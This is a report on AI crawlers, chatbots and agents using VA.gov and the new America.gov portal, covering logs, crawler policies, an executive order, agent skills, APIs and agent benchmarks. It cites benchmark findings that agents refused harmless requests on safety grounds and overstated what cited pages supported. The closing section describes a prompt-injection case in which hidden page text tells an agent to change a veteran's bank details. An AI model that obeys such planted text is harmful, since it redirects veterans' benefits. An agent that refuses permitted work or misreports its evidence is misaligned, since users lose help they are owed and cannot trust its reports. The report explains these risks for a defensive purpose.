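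Crawler traffic is easy to misread because there is so much of it. Maryland received nearly 12 million requests from 15 AI crawlers in 30 days, the state's AI product director, Ray Bell, said in StateScoop's *AI agents are swarming. Does your website need an llms.txt file?* That is about two requests for every resident, clearly more than the number of questions Marylanders were asking. A similar figure from VA would reveal almost nothing about veterans.

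A declared name doesn't prove identity either, because anyone can write a program that uses the name GPTBot. VA can catch many false names by checking the program's internet address against the lists that some AI companies publish.

Which AI visits OIT can see also depends on the records it consults. VA.gov's pages load Google Tag Manager, which website owners commonly use to run visitor-counting tools. These tools generally depend on scripts, so they miss AI software that takes only the HTML, even though the server's log includes it. If one of the outside companies behind VA's "security wrapper" blocks a request before it reaches VA, the only record may be in that company's log.

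Even a complete log omits people who get an answer without triggering a visit to the site. According to StateScoop, the Pew Research Center found in July 2025 that Google users who see an AI summary are roughly half as likely to click on a link in the results. VA's logs could therefore understate how many veterans rely on AI, although a careless count of crawlers would inflate the number.

Schwartz's claim is believable, but nobody outside VA can check it. The public could judge it better if VA published a monthly count of live fetches, separate from crawler traffic and excluding traffic falsely labeled as coming from AI tools.

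### Making the text easier to extract

VA can prevent some of these failures by sending the complete text, headings and links in the HTML, which web developers call server rendering. Tools that read only HTML can't use content that a script adds later. VA already uses server rendering for the body of the PACT Act page, but evidently hadn't used it for the homepage lists in the November copy.

VA may be able to restore the missing questions by using another version of the accordion in the same demonstration file. That version puts the heading inside the panel as ordinary text, where extraction software is more likely to keep it.

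Writers can also help by putting the year in every deadline, repeating a key condition in the sentence that states who is eligible, and using headings that make sense on their own. VA does this inconsistently. "Am I eligible for VA health care under the PACT Act?" is an excellent heading, close to what a veteran would type, but the answer below it refers the reader to another page for the "basic service and discharge requirements".

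Structured data is a more formal approach, in which the site owner adds labels to the code to mark text as a question, an answer or a date, using a vocabulary shared across the web. VA uses simple labels for whole pages, such as the machine-readable title, description and date on the homepage and *Getting started with VA*. VA News uses more detailed labels. The code of Copeland (2026), *More Veterans are choosing VA healthcare*, includes the time of publication, 2:30 p.m. on October 6, with its time zone. But extraction software may discard these labels with the rest of the code.

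There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether headings, structured data or visible dates make assistants' answers more accurate. Good headings are worth having regardless, because screen reader users rely on them. The benefit of structured data is less certain. VA could run a small test by asking several assistants the same 50 questions before and after adding it to a page, and counting how many answers include the right conditions and dates.

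### Letting AI tools in

Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Crawlers usually obey it, but nothing forces them to. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao compared these files and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. They didn't test assistants' answers, so the study doesn't show that blocking makes assistants less accurate. But it suggests that when careful publishers block AI crawlers, more of what assistants can still read comes from unreliable sites. If VA blocked them, assistants would still find reprints like the one in Manchester, along with the websites of companies that want veterans' business.

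VA seems to have left its site open to AI crawlers. StackFox, an online tracker of crawler policies, reports in *va.gov* (2026) that VA.gov's robots.txt placed no restrictions on them as of February 10, 2026. However, Senthor's *AI Visibility of U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs* reports that the site accepts only 44.4% of AI bots. Both could be right if robots.txt admits every crawler while VA's security systems turn some away. But Senthor's figure is hard to rely on, because Senthor rates the site as both "wide open" and "invisible to AI" and uses 44.4 as an overall score, a share of bots and a share of content.

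VA.gov could still be blocking some AI tools by accident. Crosby Burns, the chief digital and innovation officer of Marin County, California, told StateScoop that his county's security-first approach had been blocking many harmless bots. This unintentionally kept public information from people who relied on those bots. VA has its own new security wrapper, and Schwartz hasn't said how it treats AI tools. OIT could find out by counting refused requests in its own logs and its contractors' logs.

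Parse (2026), a company that tracks what AI systems say about organizations, found in August that va.gov was the most-cited source in AI answers about VA, with 12% of citations. Another VA address, benefits.va.gov, was also among the top sources, so the department's full share is higher. Other top sources included the personal finance site NerdWallet and the mortgage lender AmeriSave, and the phrases that AI used most about VA concerned loans with no down payment. The figures may therefore reflect answers about home loans more than answers about health care.

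VA also uses a robots tag in the code of individual pages to give search engines instructions. On VA News, it allows them to list an article and show an excerpt of any length. On the homepage of *ChooseVA* (2024), it asks them not to list the page or follow its links. This is odd for a site meant to persuade veterans to apply for benefits. VA may prefer to send searchers to VA.gov, or someone may have forgotten to change the setting. An assistant that depends on a search index would be unlikely to find the page, though one with the address could still fetch it.

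The newest idea is llms.txt, a plain text file that points AI tools to a site's most important pages and explains how to use them. Software developer Jeremy Howard proposed it as a companion to robots.txt. UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, publishes robots.txt on each of its sites, along with two files in the style of llms.txt: a short guide of 1 to 5 kilobytes and a fuller one of 10 to 100 kilobytes. Maryland was the only state with an llms.txt file on its main website when StateScoop wrote about it. VA doesn't appear to have announced one.

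There is little evidence that llms.txt helps AI tools. John Mueller, Google's search advocate, said in summer 2025 that no AI system was using the files, though he later said there was no harm in creating one and watching what happened. Bell reported "significant requests" for Maryland's file within days of posting it, but crawlers download almost anything, so the requests don't show that AI tools used the file. Luke Fretwell, who created a tool that checks government websites against web standards, thinks robots.txt can already do the job.

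A short list of VA's current eligibility pages might help an assistant choose the PACT Act page over a 2023 press release, and it would take little work to write. But VA shouldn't expect the file to control the answer. Maryland uses its file to tell AI tools not to infer eligibility beyond what the state has published. The truck driver is asking for that kind of inference, and an assistant that never opens the file will still make it.

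## America.gov and what it requires of Veterans Affairs

VA has little influence over how OpenAI or Google build the assistants that read its pages. It should have more influence over America.gov, because another part of the federal government runs the site. But Trump has ordered agencies to connect many of their services to America.gov, so VA will have to change some of its systems.

GSA has run a general government portal since 2000, first as FirstGov and later as USA.gov. It mostly sorts links by topic. America.gov adds a chatbot and, if the plans hold, will let people finish some tasks without leaving the site.

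### The National Design Studio

The National Design Studio, a White House team, built America.gov. Trump created the studio in August 2025 with an executive order, *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design*, in which he complained of "digital potholes" in federal services. The studio's original job was to advise agencies on making their websites and physical properties more usable and better looking, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, but a year later it had its own national service.

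Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, leads the studio as chief design officer. Trump named Edward Coristine as the project's lead engineer, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026). Coristine came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk founded. The studio's chief information officer, Mary Bati, joined on loan in July 2026 after 19 years at the State Department, which may be one reason passports come first in the studio's plans.

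### From a question to a link

America.gov opens with a search bar and suggestions, such as booking a campsite or replacing a Social Security card. A person types a question, and a chatbot replies with an explanation and links to the relevant federal websites. The site's operators say it brings together information from roughly 29,000 government websites.

Gebbia told CNBC that America.gov runs on two LLMs, Gemini from Google and Grok from Musk's xAI. He doesn't seem to have explained how the site uses each one. One might write the answers while the other checks them, or each might answer some of the questions. Anyone testing America.gov on VA benefits should ask each question several times, because different models may answer the same question for different people.

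At the launch, Gebbia said that America.gov was "trained specifically on one official source of truth: The United States Government". He was probably using "trained" loosely. Google and xAI trained these models on text from all over the web, and he also said that changes to government websites would be available to the platform immediately, but nobody can retrain an LLM that fast. Retrieval fits his description better. If the platform uses retrieval, the models still have everything else they learned, and may draw on it when the federal pages don't fully answer a question.

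Limiting the search to official sites would help. The former truck driver who wants to enroll in VA health care wouldn't get an answer drawn from a news site's old reprint or a claims company's sales page. But official pages can also be outdated or inconsistent. The search could still draw on VA's 2023 press release about a September 30 deadline, or on the three VA pages with conflicting information about National Guard members.

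Early reviews were mixed. TechRadar's reviewer found America.gov useful but wasn't sure about trusting where it was heading (*America.gov wants AI to deal with government bureaucracy for you*). The chatbot contradicted Trump on its first day and then dodged political questions, as Stan (2026) reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. Neither report offers much evidence of how well the chatbot answers questions about VA eligibility. Testing that would mean asking it a few hundred such questions and checking the answers against VA's rules.

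### What happens to the question

A privacy notice above the chat includes the instruction to "share only what's needed" and a warning that America.gov may use people's approximate location, which could help a veteran looking for the nearest clinic. According to the notice, which FedScoop quotes, the site's "AI providers do not retain your prompts or responses". Under the notice's terms, America.gov itself can cache a reply for up to two hours. It labels the reply with a hash of the question and doesn't store the question's wording.

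A cache is a temporary store of answers that the software can reuse. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. When a question comes in, the software computes its hash and looks for a match in the cache. If it finds one, it can send the stored answer without running an LLM again. The software never needs to keep the question itself because it compares only hashes.

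This design is sensible, but it hides less than it might seem to. A hash can't be reversed to recover the question, but someone who obtained the cache could hash likely questions, such as "how do I appeal a PTSD rating", and look for matches, unless the studio adds a secret value to each question before hashing it. The stored response can also reveal what the user typed. If the truck driver describes his service, for example, the reply might repeat that he was in Iraq in 2005 and left the Army in 2006. But under the notice this exposure lasts at most two hours, and nothing in the notice suggests that the cache includes names. Gebbia's "immediately" is also slightly too strong, because someone who types exactly the same words as an earlier user could get a cached answer that predates VA's latest correction.

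The promise about retention applies to the AI companies but not the government. The privacy policy on the site partly fills that gap by ruling out web tracking and saved conversations, according to Bureaucracy Times, which cites Nextgov. Veterans still have reason to be careful about what they type, because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers what they tell a VA doctor but probably not what they tell America.gov, which isn't a health care provider.

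On launch day it was unclear how the government had procured the two models or how they would protect users' privacy, and the White House didn't immediately answer FedScoop's questions about either. Neither the White House nor GSA appears to have published the contracts since. GSA's OneGov program offers agencies AI services at almost no cost, so the studio may have used an existing OneGov deal, but that is a guess.

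Without the contracts, the public can't tell what backs up the statement about retention. A supplier's promise to delete prompts is more credible if the government can audit it and penalize the supplier for breaking it. The choice of Grok also raises a question about favoritism, because Trump credited Musk at the launch with first envisioning the change in government technology and bringing in the people to do it. There is no evidence that xAI got the work unfairly. Publishing the contract and the reasons for choosing each supplier would be the ordinary way to show that the choice was fair.

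### Executive Order 14432

At the launch, Trump signed Executive Order 14432, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov". The order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*. GSA, the studio, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, share responsibility for the platform. Trump told them to make the site "the single point of entry for Americans to access covered services online".

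Bureaucracy Times went through the published order by section. These are the provisions that affect VA most:

| Provision | What it provides | Likely effect on VA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | America.gov is a point of entry "through which an individual may sign in" | Veterans could reach VA services after signing in somewhere other than VA.gov |
| Section 2(c) | Unified access will not create a centralized federal system of records about the American people | VA keeps its own claim files and medical records |
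| Section 2(e) | AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent | The promise extends to answers about VA benefits, which depend on VA's text |
| Section 4(b) | GSA must build Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, into America.gov | A veteran would need a Login.gov account to use VA services there |
| Section 5(b)(iii) | Every agency must complete its integration with Login.gov | VA has work to finish on its own systems |
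| Covered services | Services with more than 100,000 users a year, with some exclusions | VA's busiest online services almost certainly qualify |

The Login.gov requirement builds on an earlier memo, OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026). Greenberg Traurig says that integration must comply with the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on how agencies handle personal records.

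**Covered services.** People checked the status of a claim or appeal more than 500,000 times in November 2026. Even if each person checked five times, more than 100,000 people used the service that month. People are also filing disability claims online at a rate of more than 500,000 a year. Smaller programs are less certain to be covered. For example, few people apply each year for VA grants to adapt the homes of severely disabled veterans.

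Whether those grants are covered may depend on what OMB counts as one service. If OMB treats VA.gov as a single service, everything on it passes the threshold. If OMB counts each benefit or form separately, VA's popular services could end up on America.gov and its obscure ones, which veterans have the most trouble finding, only on VA.gov.

The order excludes IRS tax filing, the intelligence agencies and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The last exclusion affects veterans directly, because the order doesn't require milConnect, where veterans request their service records, to connect to America.gov. The department could still choose to connect it.

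**No central system of records.** Under the Privacy Act, a "system of records" is a group of records under an agency's control from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. VA's claim files are a clear example. If America.gov retrieves a veteran's claim status from VA each time she wants to see it and keeps no copy, it hasn't created a central system.

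The plans for 2027 make this promise harder to keep. Gebbia wants people to be able to track their applications on the platform. The easiest way to build that is to store a list of pending applications under each person's account, but if GSA can look up the list by account, it comes close to the legal definition of a system of records. GSA could avoid this by querying each agency every time a person checks their applications. An agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register when it sets up a system of records, so a notice from GSA covering America.gov accounts would be an early public sign that it had chosen to store the list.

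Bureaucracy Times raises a related objection. The order rules out a central store of records but requires a shared sign-in service, and the article points out that nothing in the order covers the logs such a service creates. The objection is fair, because a log showing that someone signed in to VA on Monday and Social Security's disability pages on Tuesday reveals quite a lot about the person, even though it contains no medical records.

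**Accuracy.** Section 2(e) is the provision a misled veteran would most want to rely on, but it probably won't help her much. Executive orders normally end by stating that they create no rights enforceable in court, and if this one does too, she couldn't sue over a wrong answer. Neither Bureaucracy Times nor Greenberg Traurig mentions any measure of accuracy, such as a maximum error rate.

The section could still affect VA's work. If America.gov tells a National Guard member he is eligible based on one VA page, but another VA page contradicts it, the studio can't resolve the conflict by changing the chatbot. VA has to decide which page is right and correct the other. The order may give VA's web staff a stronger argument for funding work on old pages, which is dull and gets little publicity.

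OMB has 90 days, until about December 28, 2026, to issue a memo on carrying out the order. VA will need the memo to explain what counts as a service, when each one must be connected, and whether a link is enough or VA has to let people complete the task on America.gov. It is also unclear who will pay. Schwartz said in November that the financial costs of AI were still unknown, and those for America.gov can hardly be estimated until OMB sets out what agencies must build.

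VA plans its next releases for around January. Even if OMB meets its deadline, VA would have only days or weeks to take the memo into account, so any January release is more likely to reflect what VA already wanted to do than the memo.

### The switchboard and the second phase

According to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026), America.gov for now mainly directs people to agency websites. If the mechanic asks it whether she can get paid for the ringing in her ears, she should get an explanation of disability compensation and a link to VA.gov, where she can sign in and start the claim.

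Bati calls the September launch phase one. In phase two, people would sign in to America.gov with Login.gov and find a "suite of government services". Gebbia gave the example of someone who changes her name after marriage and submits her documents without leaving the platform. He said this would come in 2027.

The name change is harder than it sounds because Social Security, the State Department and VA each hold their own record of a person's name. Trump has ruled out a central system of records, so America.gov would have to send the change to every agency concerned. Each agency would then have to check the marriage certificate or agree to trust another agency's check. If VA's system rejected the change because of a misspelling, someone would have to tell her, or she would reasonably assume that it had worked everywhere.

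Passport applications will be the first serious test of America.gov. At the launch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio outlined an application process that would take place entirely through the site. Bati said it would start to go live in December 2026 and be available to most Americans by the end of 2027. Part of the process already exists, since the State Department has let many adults renew their passports online since 2024. The December start could be a small trial, and the year between the two dates suggests that the department expects to add applicants gradually.

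Success with passports wouldn't show that America.gov could handle a disability claim. A passport application mostly depends on identity and citizenship, which people prove with a few standard documents. For a disability claim, VA has to determine whether the veteran has a condition, whether it is connected to her service, and how severe it is. That usually takes medical records and often an exam. It would be more natural for VA to start with benefits letter downloads and claim status checks, because neither requires a decision.

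No one appears to have announced a date for completing any VA task on America.gov.

### Who decides a claim

Bati has been firm that the platform won't make agencies' decisions. She said that the White House, the studio and GSA, which hosts the infrastructure, "don't own" the functions that America.gov will offer. They aren't "adjudicating passports", she said, and the State Department runs the underlying passport system.

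The same arrangement would leave VA in charge of nearly everything that determines whether the mechanic gets paid. America.gov might explain the benefit, sign her in and collect her answers. Without the studio's involvement, VA would write the questions, gather her records, arrange the exam, decide whether her service caused the tinnitus and set the rating. If she disagreed, she would use VA's review process and could eventually go to court.

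A delay in the handover from America.gov to VA could still reduce how much she receives. VA generally dates disability compensation from the day it receives the claim, or the day the entitlement arose if that is later, and the money starts to accrue on the first day of the following month. If VA receives her claim on December 31, her compensation accrues from January 1. If America.gov holds up the claim for two days, VA receives it on January 2 and she would lose a month's compensation, because the money would accrue from February 1.

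When a signed-in veteran starts a disability claim on VA.gov and saves it, VA treats this as an intent to file and generally honors that date if she completes the claim within a year. VA's regulation, 38 CFR 3.155(b), refers to applications saved in VA's own web-based system, so a form saved on America.gov might not count. VA would have to settle this before it let anyone start a claim on America.gov, either by having the form save directly to VA's system or by changing the rule.

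Responsibility for mistakes is also less clear than Bati describes. If America.gov's chatbot wrongly told the mechanic that tinnitus wasn't eligible and she never applied, VA would have made no decision for her to appeal. America.gov would have affected the outcome even though it has no power to decide claims.

### What VA and America.gov are doing together

Apart from Schwartz's brief mention of the collaboration in November, the only public information about it comes from a few remarks by other officials. At the September launch, Mehmet Oz, who runs the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, presented a plan for people to verify their identities through Login.gov and pass that information to his agency, the Social Security Administration and VA. This account comes from Nextgov, as relayed by Bureaucracy Times. Bati said her team was working with agencies to "expose some of the services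 they have available", but the remarks FedScoop quotes don't mention VA.

These remarks leave unclear how much work VA has done. Staff may have only met the studio a few times and sent it a list of important pages, or engineers may already be connecting VA's claims systems to America.gov. Schwartz's interest in how LLMs navigate VA.gov suggests something closer to the first, because a team that had built a direct connection would have less need to study how they do so.

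VA hasn't said whether its benefits experts check America.gov's answers about VA, though this would be one of the most useful things they could do. It also hasn't said whether the studio tells VA what veterans ask. America.gov's stated policy is to save no conversations, so the studio may have little to pass on beyond counts of how often people follow a link to VA. These would still help VA, which struggles to tell from its own logs how many people reach it through AI.

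VA will also have to decide what its own chatbot is for. VA plans to let that chatbot give personalized help to people who sign in, and the studio plans to offer signed-in services on America.gov. A veteran could soon be able to discuss his claim with two government chatbots, built by different teams, that might give different answers. VA's chatbot would have the advantage of being closer to the records and the staff who can correct them.

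### Criticism of the portal approach

When America.gov launched, public-sector technologists said the real test would be whether it could securely make services easier to get, and that the chatbot did not yet do this, according to a later FedScoop summary. Bati seemed to accept that standard, saying the greatest sign of success would be the hours the platform saves Americans. A site that only directs people to other pages can reduce the time they spend looking for the right page, but not the time they spend using it.

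In October, a group of former government technology leaders went further and proposed changing the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enroll people in federal and state benefit programs (Robles, 2026, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*).

This argument applies well to VA. A 70-year-old wartime veteran with very little income may qualify for a VA pension, which depends partly on income, and for food assistance through his state. America.gov can give him links to both programs, but he will have to report the same income twice, on different forms and under different rules. If his income changes, he has to tell both programs. A better chatbot would explain the process more clearly but wouldn't reduce his paperwork.

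As Bati describes it, the studio's position leaves little room for such changes. If agencies own the functions, the studio can't redesign how VA assesses a pension, let alone do so for a state. The studio could reply that a portal is worth having in the meantime. Some people miss out on benefits because they never learn that they can apply, like the truck driver who had gone without VA health care since 2006. A good answer with a link might be all he needs. A portal is also much quicker to build. Congress wrote many of VA's eligibility rules into law, and VA can't drop a question from a form if the law requires the answer.

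The former officials are still right about where most of the time goes. The mechanic might spend ten minutes finding the correct form, then several hours collecting evidence and months waiting for a decision. America.gov currently helps with finding the form. Phase two might make the form quicker to complete, especially if it fills in information VA already has, but VA would still need to get the evidence and weigh it.

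Connecting the eligibility systems would create privacy problems because VA and the states would have to share information about people's income. The Privacy Act generally requires a written agreement before a federal agency matches its computer records with another agency's to check eligibility for benefits. VA and the states could share less by exchanging only answers to narrow questions. For example, a state could ask whether a veteran's VA pension exceeds a certain amount, and VA could answer yes or no without sending the veteran's file.

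## How an AI agent could carry out tasks on VA.gov

For now, America.gov sends veterans to VA's pages, where they do the task themselves. Schwartz's plan to "build skills" from watching how LLMs use the site may mean OIT wants AI agents to do more of the task. According to Will, he was thinking of a younger generation of veterans who may use AI more.

VA hasn't published a format for these skills or said who would use them. The users could be veterans' own agents, VA's chatbot, America.gov or VA's call-center staff. Each would need different instructions, because a veteran's agent works outside VA's systems and a staff tool works inside them.

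### What a skill contains

The best-known format is Agent Skills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder that, according to the standard's website, must contain a text file with a name, a short description and instructions. The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and scripts.

Suppose VA wrote a skill for changing an address. When the former aircraft mechanic's agent starts up, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill. The address skill's description might read "Use when a veteran wants VA to send mail to a new address." Later, she tells the agent, "Let the VA know I moved." Her request matches that description, so the agent loads the skill's full instructions and follows them, opening the skill's other files only if it needs them.

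Loading skills in stages keeps the LLM's input short, even with many installed. It also means a badly written description can make a good skill useless. If VA's description were "Maintain correspondence records", the agent might never open the file.

Scripts are useful for work that must produce the same result every time, such as extracting every field from a form, where an LLM might skip one. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files that includes a script for this.

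Anthropic also advises developers to run agents on typical tasks first, see where they struggle, and write skills to fill those gaps. Schwartz described a very similar process, which is the best reason to think he was using "skills" in this technical sense. Since server logs don't record what an agent's user wanted, OIT would need to run agents itself on test accounts, with tasks it chose.

### Three ways to change a mailing address

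VA's instructions for changing an address on the website, which predate the redesign, have about ten steps. The veteran opens the sign-in page, chooses a sign-in service, and enters her details and then a one-time code. She opens the menu under her name, selects "Profile" and then "Manage your contact information", and selects "Edit" next to the right address. Then she types the new address and saves it.

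An agent could go through these steps on the page, with or without a skill. It could also bypass the page and use an API, a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. All three methods require her permission and some form of sign-in.

| | Web page alone | Web page with a VA-written skill | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The new address and a signed-in session | The same, plus the skill's files | The new address in fixed fields, the ID of the existing address, and proof of permission |
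| Steps | Find the contact details, edit the right address, save | Ask which address and which benefits she means, edit and save, then check the saved address | Submit the address for validation, then submit the update |
| Output | A changed page that the agent has to interpret | The same, plus a list of offices she still has to contact | A transaction number and a status |
| Likely failures | Wrong button, wrong address, a filter that blocks the agent | Outdated instructions, a skill that never loads, a fake skill | Expired permission, a timeout, a valid request to change the wrong address |
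| Who maintains it | VA maintains the page and the AI company maintains the agent | VA also has to update the skill whenever the page or the rules change | VA maintains the API, and someone has to maintain the agent's connection to it |

A skill could tell an agent where an address change also has to be made outside the VA.gov profile. A capable agent can probably find the "Edit" button without help, but it is less likely to know about these exceptions. According to VA's page on changing an address, a change in the profile reaches many benefits but not home loans, the Foreign Medical Program or life insurance, which keep separate records. If the mechanic has Veterans' Group Life Insurance, she has to update her address with Prudential, online or by letter. An agent that used only the profile page could save the address correctly but wrongly tell her that it had been updated everywhere.

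VA would have to keep the skill current. If a January release renamed "Manage your contact information", most agents could adapt, but if it also added life insurance to the shared profile, they would have no way to detect that. People may also keep old copies of a skill on their own computers, where VA can't correct them, so an expiry date in the instructions would help.

VA's published specification for its mobile app's API shows what the third method involves. To change an address, the app first submits the new one for validation. VA's system returns one or more suggested addresses, each with a confidence score, a note on whether mail can reach it, and a numeric key. The app then submits the update. If the user insists on an address that failed validation, the app includes the key to override the failed validation. VA's system replies with a transaction number and a status such as "COMPLETED_SUCCESS".

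This is much easier for software to interpret than a web page, but software can still make mistakes. The specification's sample reply lists two suggested addresses in Brooklyn, on North 1st Street and South 1st Street. Both have a confidence score of 100, but one is marked "UNDELIVERABLE". Software that checked only the score could pick the wrong street. The app also has to label each address as "CORRESPONDENCE", for mail, or "RESIDENCE/CHOICE", for home. An agent that used the wrong label would change the wrong record and still get a success message.

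If a request times out, the agent can't tell whether VA saved the change, so it should check the profile before trying again. Repeating an address change does no harm, but resubmitting a claim might create a duplicate.

**The Model Context Protocol.** An agent needs a way to find out what an API can do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), another open standard that began at Anthropic, is a common way to connect AI systems to tools. A program called an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. An address tool might require a street, city, state, ZIP code and address type. The agent fills these in, and the server sends them to VA's API as a request and returns the reply.

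MCP and skills can work together. The skill could hold the advice about life insurance, and the MCP server could make the change. MCP only standardizes the connection, so VA would still decide whether to accept the request.

### VA's public APIs and who may use them

VA already offers outside developers APIs through a platform called Lighthouse. API Evangelist's *VA Lighthouse*, a profile by a consultancy that sells API services, lists 35 of them as of July 2026. Approved software can use them to submit disability claims, file an intent to claim, check appeals, generate benefits letters and retrieve a veteran's service history. Anyone can use some of the APIs to look up public information, such as clinic locations and forms. VA doesn't charge approved companies per request.

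The list includes an API for validating addresses and one for direct deposit, but none for changing a mailing address. VA does have services that do this. In the federal data catalog, VA's *VIERS Contact Information Service (VCIS)* (2019) describes a service that can create, update, retrieve and delete veterans' contact information, and VA's *Enterprise Contact Information Service (eCIS)* (2019) describes the authoritative source of that information. Both entries are labeled "non-public", so it seems that VA's own software can change an address through an API but an outside agent cannot.

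VA could open it up, since the department appears to have widened access before. In December 2020, VA's *vets-api-clients*, a guide for outside developers, listed address validation, appeals status and decision reviews as internal APIs. All three are on API Evangelist's 2026 list, though being listed there doesn't prove that any developer can get access.

Developers get access in two stages. VA's *Environments for developing APIs* recommends letting them sign up for a test version immediately, without approval from VA staff. The test version must behave like the real one but contain no personal information. To use real records, a company has to show VA how its product will use them and enter into a type of agreement that VA's lawyers have approved. VA must also cancel the credentials of companies that stop using them.

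The veteran then signs in with VA and approves the company's request, so the company never needs her password. These rules suit a company with one product and a clear purpose better than they suit the maker of a general-purpose agent, who can't demonstrate in advance everything that millions of people might ask the agent to do.

API Evangelist gave VA no points for MCP servers or agent skills when it scored the platform on July 27. API Evangelist looks only at public material, so VA may have built either one privately, or since that date. VA also got no points for idempotency, which lets software repeat a request without carrying out the action twice. API Evangelist classes 53 of the 116 operations in VA's APIs as "acting", which presumably means that they change something. A developer who wants to connect agents to those operations would first need to handle repeated requests.

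### How well agents do on real websites

No public test appears to cover agents on VA.gov, so the best evidence comes from other live sites. The closest match, *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms. The tasks included job applications, bookings and purchases, and most required agents to fill in detailed forms correctly. A person first completed each task to provide a reference. When an agent tried to submit the final form, the researchers' software captured the contents and blocked the submission.

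Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 51 of the 153 tasks (33.3%). Qwen 3.5 came second with 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, a possible conflict of interest, but human reviewers gave it a slightly higher score of 34.6%. Its attempts cost an average of $7.51 each, while a veteran can do the same tasks by phone for free.

AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so the 33.3% figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The reasons agents failed may stay relevant for longer. Some agents got details wrong, but others ran into anti-bot systems, refused harmless requests on safety grounds or stopped just before the final step.

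The more recent *EverydayBench* (November 2026) tested 23 agent configurations on 77 live-web tasks, which had success criteria fixed in advance but no single correct answer. The best configuration passed 42 tasks (54.55%). Agents lost the most points on research, and the better agents typically lost them by claiming more than the page they cited could support. That is a serious weakness in an agent that explains eligibility rules, but it matters less for changing an address, which requires hardly any research.

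Schwartz's interest in how LLMs "navigate" may therefore cover only part of the problem. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,550 tasks on 800 websites that scores navigation separately from finishing the whole task. Its main finding, according to *WebFovea* (2026), is that success at navigation isn't enough to predict whether an agent will complete the task. Among the whole-task results *WebFovea* lists, an agent using Kimi K3 scored 28% and an older one using GPT-4o scored 9%. OIT could see in its logs that agents regularly reach the profile page but still not know how many save the right address.

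Tasks that involve more than one site are even harder. *GTA* (2026) reports tests from May in which an agent had to combine information from two health websites. The agent succeeded on 12.5% of tasks for the best pair of sites listed and 4.2% for the worst. The mechanic's move could be this kind of task, since her agent might have to use both VA.gov and Prudential's site.

*RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) compared how well chatbots described public services in 166 countries with how well agents could reach one service, usually the page for getting a birth certificate. The chatbots scored higher in every country, rich or poor. The size of the gap means little because the two scores measure different things, but its consistency is striking. The paper recommends stable web addresses, direct links to particular services, less reliance on scripts that build the page in the browser,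 and more carefully adjusted bot controls.

None of these tests can show whether an agent is ready for VA's site, so VA would have to build its own. ClawBench excluded some changes to account settings and tasks that required a code sent to a phone, so it would probably have left out the mechanic's address change. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed more than 1,300 papers on such tests and found none that met all of their criteria for government use, which included realistic public-sector tasks and a check on how the agent reached its result.

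### How small errors add up

A task with many steps can fail often even if each step is reliable. If an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete all ten steps of the address change about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). To reach 99% overall, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

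An agent is more likely to finish the task if it has fewer steps to complete. If the mechanic signs in herself, the agent has six steps left and succeeds about 89% of the time. If VA also gave agents a direct link to her contact information, one step would replace three, and the success rate would rise to about 92%.

Error recovery helps more. If the agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes, for example by backing out of the wrong menu, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 90%. If it fixes nine mistakes in ten, the chance is about 98%. VA can make recovery easier with clear error messages and a working "Back" button, which people also appreciate.

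A confirmation screen, by contrast, lets the mechanic check the address before the agent saves it. In a hypothetical 100 attempts, 82 succeed, the agent gets stuck in eight, and it is about to save a wrong address in the other ten. If the mechanic would catch eight of those ten errors, only two wrong addresses get through. The screen itself doesn't complete any more tasks, but the agent can now retry the 16 known failures. At the same success rate, it would complete about 13 of them, for a total of 95.

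These numbers are invented. The benefit depends on who checks the confirmation screen. If the agent misread "Apt 16" in the mechanic's message as "Apt 10", it will probably approve "Apt 10" on the screen as well. The mechanic is more likely to notice the error, but people skim.

The steps in a real task aren't independent either. If a bot filter blocks an agent at the first step, the agent never reaches the other nine, and trying again won't help. An agent that handles the first few pages well is likely to handle the rest well too. The simple formula can therefore underestimate success on long tasks and overestimate how much retries help.

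### Instructions hidden in a page

An LLM receives its user's request and the text of a web page in much the same form, so it can mistake text on the page for an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this.

Suppose the mechanic's agent looks up how to report a move and opens a blog post about VA benefits. Its author has added an instruction for AI agents to open the reader's VA profile and replace her bank account number. The instruction is in white letters on a white background, so the mechanic can't see it, but her agent can read it. If the agent obeys while she is signed in to VA.gov, VA receives what looks like an ordinary request from her account.

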